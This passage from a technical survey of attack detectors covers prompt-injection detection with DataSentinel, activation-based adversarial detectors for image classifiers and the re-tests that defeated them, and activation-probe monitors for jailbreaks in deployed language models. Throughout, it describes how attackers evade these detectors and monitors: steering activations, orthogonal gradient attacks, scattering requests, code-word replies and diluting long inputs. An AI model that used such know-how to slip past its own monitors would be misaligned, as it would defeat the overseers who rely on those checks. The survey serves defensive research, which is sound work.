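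The main tests used Mistral-7B as the detecting model and Llama 3 8B as the protected model. They covered the same seven kinds of task as the 2023 benchmark, with nine attacks and 35,700 attacked texts. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of attacks in any setting, and usually none. Without the special training, known-answer detection missed up to 21% of attacks made by an optimiser called NeuralExec. A check took about 1.6 seconds, while the protected model took 15.3 seconds to process a task.

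DataSentinel wrongly flagged only one of 700 clean texts. If that rate held in use, and one text in 10,000 contained an attack, about one alarm in 15 would be real. That would be far better than the perplexity filters achieved, but 700 texts are too few to establish such a low rate. The texts were also short, such as single sentences and text messages, whereas emails and web pages often contain legitimate requests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag harmless instructions, such as a user's own note about how to process a document, and suggest that using the chat history could help.

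DataSentinel also does worse on some attacks outside its intended use. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested it on queries that try to make an application reveal its hidden instructions, and it flagged only 38.3% of them. Many of these queries ask for the instructions without trying to hijack another task. In the original tests, DataSentinel had caught every attack from an optimiser built to steal instructions, but that success did not extend to these queries.

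### Attackers who know about the test

Liu and colleagues also tested DataSentinel against attackers who had full access to both models and knew everything about the detector except the key. It caught all the attacks in two hand-written sets. On six of the seven target tasks, it missed at most 6% of the attacks generated by an optimiser. On those six tasks, the untrained detector missed 18% to 53%, and a version trained without the simulated attacker missed 16% to 43%. Training against an attacker who adapts therefore made a large difference in this test.

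For the remaining target task, sentiment analysis, DataSentinel missed 87% of the optimised attacks. The injected task was also sentiment analysis, so the attacker didn't need an instruction to change the model's task, only words that made it misjudge the review. A review containing such words is an ordinary adversarial input, and Liu and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's re-test of ten detectors as evidence that such inputs are hard to detect.

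*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who understood the test could usually evade DataSentinel and still divert the protected model, without access to either model's weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) separately reports that attacks bypassed DataSentinel in every case on two tasks. The low miss rates in the original DataSentinel paper therefore hold only for the attacks it tested.

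The papers also disagree about how often the untrained detector flags clean texts. Liu and colleagues report 1% to 10%, depending on the task, whereas Choudhary and colleagues report 79% to 100%. Both groups used a version of Mistral-7B, but differences in the version or set-up might explain the gap. The disagreement makes it hard to tell how much of DataSentinel's low false positive rate comes from its training.

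Choudhary and colleagues doubt that small repairs would be enough. More training can't cover every way of wording an attack, and they expect attackers to adapt even if the defender hides the detection instruction. Testing every slice of a text separately is impractical for long texts, since a 1,000-word document has about 500,000 continuous slices. They recommend designing detection so that the model doesn't have to follow the suspicious text, and examining how the model reaches its answer, for instance by tracing which parts of the text influence it.

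All five DataSentinel researchers also worked on a broader reassessment, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), published before Choudhary and colleagues' paper. In it, Jia, Shao and colleagues found that existing defences were less successful than originally reported. They call for testing defences against adaptive attacks and on varied tasks, and for checking that a defence doesn't damage the model's general abilities.

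If the detecting model no longer has to follow the text, the defender can ask it whether the text contains an attack. GPT-4 wrongly flagged many clean texts when asked a similar question in 2023, and false alarms remain a problem. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests detection on web pages, found that strong detectors still rejected many harmless pages. It also tested fifteen models and found that in 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged it in a separate detection test. A separate check can therefore catch attacks even when it uses the same model.

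### Comparison with cutting out an image region

Known-answer detection and SentiNet both detect attacks by their effect on the model rather than their appearance. Known-answer detection tests the whole text, so it doesn't need a heatmap, which an attacker could manipulate. But a failed test doesn't show which part of the text caused the failure.

Known-answer detection also has no equivalent of SentiNet's noise control. A long or confusing document with no injection might still cause a model to fail to repeat the key. A defender could estimate how often this happens by running the test on harmless documents of similar length.

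The biggest difference is that the tested text can contain instructions for the detecting model. An image classifier performs the same task on every image and doesn't take instructions from the picture. A language model reads the defender's instruction and the suspicious text together, so an attacker can write one text to target both the detecting model and the protected model.

Some newer methods try to find the hostile part of a text. *PromptLocate* (2025) splits the text into segments and identifies those that contain injected instructions. An injection may also include data for the model to process, so it also has to determine how far the attack extends. It does this partly by checking whether a language model assigns later text a higher probability when the suspicious segments are left out. If so, those segments probably don't belong to the original document.

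An application that can locate an injection could remove it and continue with the user's task, much as Februus repairs an image before classifying it. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) tests two ways to remove injections: deleting whole segments that contain injected instructions, and training a model to pick out only the instructions. Unlike the removed part of an image, deleted text doesn't need to be filled in, but deleting too much could remove information the user wanted.

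## Checking activations against those of ordinary inputs: invariants and distances

An activation detector checks whether the numbers inside a model lie too far from those that ordinary inputs produce, whereas known-answer detection examines what the model outputs when given a suspicious text. The main example is NIC, a 2019 detector that checks each layer of an image classifier and the step from one layer to the next. Like simpler detectors, NIC needs a definition of "too far".

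### Two measures of distance

An obvious approach is to average the activations of each class and measure how far a new input lies from the nearest average. Ordinary distance works badly for this, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the difference. Let $h_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$, $\mu_{l,c}$ their average over clean images of class $c$, and $\Sigma_l$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The squared distance is

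$$M_l(x,c) = \big(h_l(x)-\mu_{l,c}\big)^T\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,\big(h_l(x)-\mu_{l,c}\big)$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are independent and have mean zero and variances 4 and 0.25. For a point $(u,v)$ the formula becomes $u^2/4 + v^2/0.25$. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are both at ordinary distance 2 from the mean, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 16. The first is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, while the second is four standard deviations away, which is very rare.

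Directions in which clean inputs hardly vary therefore count heavily. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) cites a conjecture that the score detects attacks because of these directions, and reports some support for it from a different detector. In one test, that detector's AUROC against the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 82.56 to 90.24 when the activations were rescaled so that every direction had the same variance. In the example, the same rescaling would move $(0,2)$ to $(0,4)$ and $(2,0)$ to $(1,0)$, giving ordinary squared distances from the origin of 16 and 1.

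Local intrinsic dimensionality uses no averages. It compares an input's activations with those of its $k$ nearest clean neighbours. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest, the score is

$$\mathrm{LID}_l(x) = -\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

The score is called a dimension because, if clean points fill an $m$-dimensional space evenly, the number within distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^m$, and with many neighbours the score comes out close to $m$. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a score of about 1.4. Three at distances 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1, because the nearer two are nearly as far away as the third. Attacked images tend to score high, plausibly because the attack has pushed their activations off the thin region where clean ones lie, so that no clean neighbour is particularly close.

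Neither formula includes a threshold or a way to combine several layers. In the usual versions of both detectors, the defender chooses these using examples of attacks, so both detectors also belong to the known-attack family.

### I-defender: a threshold from clean data

Zheng and Hong (2018), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties of Deep Neural Networks*, avoided attack examples altogether. Their detector, I-defender, describes the activations of each class with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions:

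$$p(h \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\ \mu_{ck}, \Sigma_{ck})$$

Each bell contributes in proportion to its weight $w_k$. With a single bell, the logarithm of this probability is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the mixture extends the same idea to classes whose activations form several clusters. I-defender rejects an input if its probability under the predicted class falls below a threshold, which Zheng and Hong set to keep 95% or 99% of the clean training images. They modelled only the fully connected layers near the end of the network, because activations in convolutional layers depend on where things are in the picture.

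They compared I-defender with the detector by Metzen and colleagues, using figures that another group had published for CIFAR-10. On a scale where guessing gives 50, that detector scored 98 on the iterative attack it had been trained on, 69 on the fast gradient sign method and 49 on DeepFool. I-defender, at its 95% setting, scored 81, 87 and 88 on the same attacks. It was clearly worse on the first and much better on the other two, as one would expect of a detector that had not been trained on any attack.

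### NIC's two checks

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, took their idea from software security. A programmer can write a check into a program that a number must never be negative, or that only certain instructions may call a function, and the program can stop if an attack breaks the rule. Such rules are called invariants. A neural network has no exact ones, so NIC learns approximate ones from clean data. (This Ma is not the Ma whose group devised the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality.)

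The first check concerns the values in each layer. NIC fits a one-class support vector machine to the activations of clean inputs. This algorithm learns a boundary around examples of a single kind. Ma and colleagues adapted it to output the probability that a new input belongs inside the boundary. On MNIST, a flat boundary caught 22% of attacks made with the fast gradient sign method, while one that can curve around clusters caught all of them.

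The second check examines how the active neurons in one layer lead to those in the next, which Ma and colleagues call provenance. Suppose that for images of class A, neurons 1, 2 and 3 in one layer normally lead to neurons 6 and 7 in the next, and that for class B, neurons 2, 3 and 4 lead to 7 and 8. An attacked image of class A might activate 1, 2 and 3 and then 7 and 8. That transition is abnormal even though each layer looks normal by itself.

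Recording these transitions neuron by neuron would be impractical, since one layer in the experiments had 802,816 neurons. NIC instead takes the network up to layer $l$, freezes the weights, and trains a new output layer on top to predict the class. For an input $x$, this produces a list of class probabilities, $D_l(x)$. For each pair of neighbouring layers, NIC joins $D_l(x)$ and $D_{l+1}(x)$ into one list and fits another one-class support vector machine to the joined lists from clean inputs.

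Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs. An early layer that detects wings and teeth may suggest a bat, and the next layer may correct this to a bird. This change is fairly common in clean images, so NIC accepts it. A change from dog to bird is rare, so NIC treats it as a sign of an attack. They found a real example of a suspicious change in a face-recognition model with a backdoor. Up to the 17th layer, the model's provisional answer was the man in the photograph, but one layer later it was the identity the attacker had chosen. The model had high confidence in both answers.

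A final one-class support vector machine takes the probabilities from all the value and provenance checks and decides whether to flag the input. Ma and colleagues give few details of this step. The whole procedure added less than 10% to the running time of small networks and less than 30% to that of large ones, because the classifier computes most of the activations anyway.

### What NIC caught

Ma and colleagues tested 11 attacks on 13 networks, making 100 attacked images for each combination. The attacker did not know about the detector. On MNIST, NIC caught every gradient-based attack, with false positive rates of 2.5% to 3.8%. The table gives detection rates for one CIFAR-10 network and one ImageNet network, using each check alone and then both together. The Carlini–Wagner attack has several versions, including one that limits the Euclidean distance and one that limits the number of altered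 pixels.

| Images | Attack | Provenance check alone | Value check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 69% | 78% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, distance | 89% | 82% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | 98% | 63% | 98% |
| ImageNet | Fast gradient sign | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 81% | 53% | 90% |
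| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, distance | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | 100% | 29% | 100% |

Both checks were needed because they catch different attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly, which shifts the values in the first few layers, where most neurons are active for any image. An attack on a few pixels leaves most values alone but activates neurons that are not normally active together with those active in earlier layers.

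NIC also caught every trojan trigger and every image from a set of attacks that imitate poor conditions by darkening the picture, covering a rectangle of it or adding black specks like dirt on a lens. By comparison, the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality caught, on average, 93% of gradient attacks on MNIST, 90% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet.

NIC's weak point was false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 4% of clean CIFAR-10 images but between 7.2% and 15.9% of clean ImageNet images, depending on the network and the test. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, a false positive rate of 14.6% would mean that only about one alarm in 1,460 was real, even if NIC detected every attack. The paper also gives inconsistent false positive rates for the ImageNet network in the table. The comparison with other detectors lists 7.2%, which is lower than the rates of all three competitors, but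 the main results list 13.8%, which is higher than the rates of two of them.

### Unusual inputs and adversarial inputs

A detector fitted only to clean data learns which inputs are common, not which are harmful. I-defender's threshold rejects 1% or 5% of clean training images by design, and those are the images with the rarest activations. Ma and colleagues attribute NIC's false alarms on ImageNet to the size and variety of the pictures, which makes sense, because when ordinary inputs are more varied, more of them lie far from the rest. NIC also had a perfect score on darkened and speckled images, but a dirty lens or a badly lit street can produce such images without any attacker. The experiment does not show how often NIC would flag one that the network had classified correctly.

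Conversely, an attack can succeed while producing common activations. Whether an image is adversarial depends on what it shows, but the detector reads only the activations. If an attacked photograph of a dog produced exactly the same activations as a real photograph of a cat at every layer the detector reads, no detector limited to those layers could flag one and pass the other, however the defender had trained it. An exact match would be hard to achieve in the early layers, which follow the pixels closely, and this is a good reason to monitor many layers. But the attacker doesn't need an exact match, only activations that fall on the passing side of the detector's threshold.

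Zheng and Hong tested an attacker who steers activations in this way. The attack pushes the image away from its true class. As long as I-defender would reject the image, the attack also pushes it towards activations typical of the most promising wrong class. I-defender's AUROC against one iterative attack fell to 59 when the attacker had the detector's parameters, and was 83 when the attacker had to build the attack on a separately trained copy. Steering hardly affected the results for the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step and so has little chance to adjust its direction.

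Zheng and Hong argue that two networks trained separately have very different activations, so an attack tuned to one will produce unusual activations in the other. The argument fits their results but does not hold for every detector. In Carlini and Wagner's re-test, most attacks that beat one copy of a trained detector also beat a second copy.

NIC has an extra defence against informed attackers. Before fitting the checks, it scales the activations randomly and rounds them, which leaves no usable gradient. It also trains several detectors with different random settings and chooses among them when an input arrives. Ma and colleagues attacked a version in which three detectors voted. They extended the Carlini–Wagner attack to limit the changes to the image, the activations at every layer, and the provisional classifications.

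A constant in this attack sets the balance between staying close to the original and fooling the system. The attack never succeeded with the constant between 0.001 and 1,000,000, a range from earlier work, but it succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without that limit. Ma and colleagues take the attack's failure within the range as evidence of robustness, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

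The attack was still slow and often distorted the images badly. On an ordinary desktop computer, making one image took about a second without a detector, 420 seconds against one detector and 1,200 seconds against three. The average distance from the original on MNIST was 3.98, compared with 2.80 for an informed attack on a rival detector called feature squeezing. Many of the example images in the paper had become unrecognisable to people. This distortion is a real problem for an attacker who needs the picture to look innocent, but twenty minutes of computing is only a minor obstacle.

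However, the attack may have been harder than necessary, because it tried to keep the activations close to those of the original image while changing the model's answer, and these aims conflict. NIC accepts any activations that are common among clean inputs, including those of real images of the wrong class. An attack that aimed for the activations of such images, as Zheng and Hong's did, might have needed smaller changes.

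### Tuning on attacks: ENAD and DLA

A defender can reduce false alarms on harmless oddities by showing the detector what attacks look like. Craighero and colleagues did this with ENAD, which combines three detectors: Mahalanobis distance, local intrinsic dimensionality and a one-class support vector machine similar to NIC's value check. Each produces a score at four layers, so every image has 12 scores $s_j(x)$. Logistic regression turns them into a probability that the image is adversarial:

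$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-b-\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,s_j(x)\big)}$$

The regression learns the weights $w_j$ from attacked images, clean images, and clean images with random noise. The noisy images are labeled harmless, so training pushes the regression to ignore deviations that noise also causes. The scores describe clean data, but how ENAD weights them depends on the attacks in the training set.

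When Craighero and colleagues trained and tested on the same attack, ENAD had the highest AUROC in 22 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack, counting one tie. The gains were largest on the hardest attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet network design, ENAD's three parts separately scored 80.88, 87.42 and 90.24 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, and ENAD scored 91.50. Combining the parts helped because each caught some attacked images that the others missed.

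The weights can make ENAD less accurate when the attack changes. Craighero and colleagues repeated the tests after training only on the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, ENAD's score against the basic iterative method with the DenseNet network fell from 99.47 to 60.27. The Mahalanobis detector alone scored 98.11, while the one based on local intrinsic dimensionality scored 31.45, far worse than guessing. The regression had apparently given weight to a score that was misleading for the new attack. This was the worst case, and on CIFAR-10 ENAD still scored above 99 against the same method. Craighero and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to choose good weights when the attack is unknown. They also expected that an informed attacker would find it hard to fool three different detectors at once, but did not test this.

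Dense-Layer-Analysis (DLA) depends much more heavily on attack examples. Sperl, Kao and colleagues (*DLA*, 2019) collect the activations of all of a classifier's fully connected layers on clean and attacked images, then train a second neural network, the alarm network, to tell the two apart. Although DLA uses activations, it belongs to the known-attack family as clearly as the detector by Metzen and colleagues, which it resembles. Sperl and colleagues recommend training a separate alarm network for each attack method.

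On MNIST, the alarm networks wrongly flagged 2% of clean images on average and missed 1% of attacks. On CIFAR-10, they wrongly flagged 22% and missed 16%. DLA had mixed success on other kinds of data. It scored 0.960 on altered film reviews and 0.820 on altered speech recordings, using a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms and gives 1 for perfect detection.

Sperl and colleagues also tested whether the alarm network was simply detecting the classifier's mistakes. They trained one to recognise clean images that the classifier had got wrong, and it failed, so the attacks seem to leave traces beyond those of an ordinary mistake. They took this and their tests across attacks as evidence that DLA would probably catch future attacks too. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because on CIFAR-10 detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack averaged only about 0.50 on the same score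 across alarm networks, most of which had not been trained on that attack.

DLA failed against an informed attacker 99% of the time on MNIST and 84.1% on CIFAR-10. Sperl and colleagues still considered this a significant improvement, because the attacker had to change the images more. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the original image rose from 0.14 to 5.06.

### The 2021 re-test

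In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues showed that such figures can depend on a badly designed attack. The usual informed attack adds the classifier's loss to the detector's score and lowers the sum. The sum can keep falling while the attack makes an image look more normal to a detector that the image already passes, even though the classifier still gives the right answer. They call this perturbation waste, because the attacker can change the image only by a limited amount and uses some of that on a goal already reached.

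Their selective attack works on one goal at a time, as Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, had done against trapdoors a year earlier. The orthogonal version also stops each step from undoing the last. If $g_f$ is the gradient for the classifier and $g_d$ the gradient for the detector, a step against the classifier uses

$$u = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d$$

This removes the part of $g_f$ that lies along $g_d$. With $g_f=(3,1)$ and $g_d=(0,2)$, the result is $(3,0)$, and a small step in that direction leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

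Bryniarski and colleagues re-tested four detectors: DLA, the trapdoor detector, the sensitivity inconsistency detector (SID) and SPAM. SID compares the classifier's output with that of a second network, which is given a transformed copy of the image. SPAM checks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. In the table, an attack succeeds if the classifier outputs a wrong class picked at random in advance and the detector, set to a false positive rate of 5%, does not flag the image. The size limits apply to the change in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

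| Detector | Success in original tests | Re-test, limit 0.01 | Re-test, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Even with DLA set to flag half of all clean images, 87% of attacks at the larger limit got through. If Sperl and colleagues used the same scale, the perturbations were also much smaller than those in their own test. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, roughly a third of the 5.06 they reported. Much of the extra distortion they counted as protection therefore seems to have come from their attack.

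For DLA and SID, Bryniarski and colleagues used the original researchers' code and trained models, and the DLA researchers confirmed the result. The evidence on SPAM is somewhat weaker because they rebuilt the detector and replaced its original classifier with a small neural network. They also warn against applying their method blindly. The orthogonal version usually does at least as well as the selective one, but against DLA at the smaller limit it succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 83% for the selective version.

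NIC was not among the four, so the re-test does not show whether it would have failed too. SPAM sorts pixel differences into whole-number bins, a step without a usable gradient, and Bryniarski and colleagues got around this with a smooth approximation. An attacker might try the same with NIC's rounding, but the random choice among detectors would still be a separate obstacle.

One response is to train the detector on attacks made with knowledge of it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a contest in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it. Metzen and colleagues used the same principle for their hardened detector in 2017.

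### Moving a detector to a new network

Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed *GraphRectify* (2026) to let an operator keep most of a trained detector when replacing the classifier it was tied to. They first train a detector for the old classifier on clean images and images attacked with projected gradient descent, so this too is partly a known-attack detector.

The detector takes the activations at four depths of the network, averages each feature map over the image, and converts the result at each depth into a vector of 128 numbers. The four vectors become the nodes of a graph, with stronger links between vectors that point in similar directions. The detector passes information along these links, then estimates the probability of an attack. It is designed this way in the hope that the relations between depths are similar across networks, even though the individual activations differ.

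When the new network arrives, GraphRectify freezes the graph part and learns only how to convert the new activations into lists that it can use. For each image it runs both networks. If $v^{\text{new}}_i$ and $v^{\text{old}}_i$ are the lists at depth $i$, the corrected list is

$$\tilde v_i = v^{\text{new}}_i + 0.1\,\tanh\!\big(R_i(v^{\text{new}}_i, v^{\text{old}}_i)\big)$$

where $R_i$ is a small trained network. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each number by at most 0.1. The old network thus guides the conversion, but the final score comes from the new one.

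Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three switches from one network to another on CIFAR-10, another set of photographs and a set of house numbers, using four attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together. The average AUROC was 0.877 for GraphRectify and 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. Reusing the old detector without adapting it gave 0.299, which means it usually rated clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. With only 1% of the new network's training data, however, training from scratch did better than GraphRectify, at 0.789 against 0.764.

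These averages suggest that the transfer works, but they are weaker evidence of security. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify classified 70.8% of images correctly. Metzen and colleagues reported about the same level for their hardened detector nine years earlier, though the tests differ too much for a close comparison. All four attacks also used the plain sum that Bryniarski and colleagues had criticised, and weighted both goals equally in every experiment.

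This may have weakened the attacks, since the most thorough one, with 100 steps, was the easiest to detect (AUROC 0.912) and the single-step attack was the hardest (0.836). More steps should help an attacker who balances the two goals well. But the attacks had already cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%, so the extra steps may have made its mistakes more confident while making the attack easier to detect. A selective or orthogonal attack would be the natural next test.

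## Activation monitors in deployed language models

The activation detectors described so far protected image classifiers in experiments. Anthropic and Google now use detectors that read activations to monitor commercial language models. These monitors look for requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, whether the user asks plainly or hides the request in a jailbreak. (Prompt injection is a different problem, since an injected instruction may be harmless in itself.)

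Reading a language model's activations costs far less than having a second model read every conversation, because the protected model has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a second model as capable as the first might double the cost of the service.

### Linear probes and out-of-distribution monitors

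At each token $t$, the model has a list of activations $h_t$. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a trained weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

$$z_t = w\cdot h_t + b \qquad\qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Suppose a probe has three weights, $(1.5, 0.5, -2)$, and $b$ is −1. A token with activations $(2, -1, 0.5)$ gets a score of $3 - 0.5 - 1 - 1 = 0.5$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.62. A token with activations $(3, 1, 0)$ gets a score of $4.5 + 0.5 - 0 - 1 = 4$, a probability of about 0.98. A real probe may have more than 100,000 weights, but the calculation is the same.

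The developer finds a linear probe's weights by training on conversations labelled harmful or harmless, so the probe is a known-attack detector, like the one by Metzen and colleagues, although both read activations. A probe can also learn to respond to the wrong features of its examples. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a probe meant to detect conversations with serious consequences. It flagged "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit", and jokes about serious subjects lowered its score.

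An out-of-distribution monitor is an activation detector in the strict sense, because the developer fits it only to ordinary requests. Some versions use the Mahalanobis distance, as image detectors do. MTK, the method in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), instead compares each prompt with a stored set of ordinary prompts. It records how the prompt's nearest neighbours in that set rank at each layer. It then flags the prompt if this sequence of ranks is unlike those of ordinary prompts.

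On Llama 2 7B, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that resembled malicious ones. On Vicuna-7B, MTK caught 85% of attacks adapted to it. These are good results for a monitor trained without examples of attacks, whereas the probes that Anthropic and Google describe all learn from labelled examples. But a false positive rate of 5% would be far too high for a service that refused every flagged request. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 530 would be real.

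### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's reply. Anthropic trained them on artificial conversations generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to computing costs.

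Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two weaknesses of this design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model reply in code words, which looked innocent to a classifier that had not read the prompt. Such attacks make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

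Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, they put a linear probe in front of it. The probe scores every conversation while the model is writing. If the score exceeds a threshold, the conversation goes to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score combines both:

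$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives a conversation a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is $1.1 - 1.8 = -0.7$, and the conversation continues. Since an alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, the probe's threshold can be set low, even if it then flags many harmless conversations.

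### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

The system has to stop a harmful reply before the model finishes it, but the training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, because the same text appears once with each label.

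Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first averaged the scores of the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not raise an alarm. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, well on the harmless side. They then weighted the loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 1. A position with a score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can therefore treat the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless at almost no cost. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation is expensive, as it should be when a single alarm can cut off the reply.

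In one comparison, probes and classifiers were each set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. A probe reading every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, almost matching the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers.

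Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and classifier could each correct some of the other's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting on the test data, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, although equal weights did nearly as well.

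### Cost, refusals and red-teaming

A probe itself uses negligible compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The second stage of the cascade, which received about 5.5% of traffic, therefore accounts for nearly all of the cascade's compute. Anthropic estimates the total at roughly 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

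Anthropic tested robustness by red-teaming, which means paying or asking people to attack a system. It offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model scored the answers, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if the answers it obtained to more than five of the questions scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. The table compares four systems from the paper.

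| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and fairly easy to verify by measurement, but some of it comes from newer models and better software. In the two-classifier cascade, the updated second stage alone used a third as much compute as the original exchange classifier.

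The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic calls it an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the first system. In the table, however, a later version of that system refused only 0.073%, and two of the alternatives refused less than the final design. The 0.05% includes any real attacks the system stopped, so the share of harmless requests refused may be slightly lower. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught them all, one alarm in five would be real. That is far better than most of the detectors described earlier, although requests for help with weapons may be much rarer than one in 10,000.

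The evidence that the final system is more robust than its predecessors is weaker. It rests on one vulnerability, which a participant found after 30 hours of work in a programme that took an estimated 1,736 hours. If every attempt had the same chance of success as attempts against the cascade of two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. At the success rate against the oldest system, this would happen about 12% of the time. The tested systems also protected different versions of Claude, and Anthropic replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between the second and third tests.

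Even so, nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the final system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. This supports Anthropic's claim that the system is hard to break, though it can't establish how much harder it is to break than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes acted as jailbreaks, which better classifiers would not have prevented.

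### Gemini and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to detect because attackers' questions resemble those of security staff and ordinary programmers.

The probes failed when prompts were much longer than those in the training data. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, whereas the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 and contained a request alongside large amounts of public code. If a probe averages its token scores, the code can outweigh the request. For example, if 100 tokens score 10 and 900 score −1, the average is 0.1. If the same 100 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 and the rest still score −1, the average is almost −1.

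Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger an alarm. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would almost never cause a false alarm, but one of 900,000 tokens would do so about 59% of the time.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It averages scores within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. If $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a weight computed from its activations, the score of the prompt is

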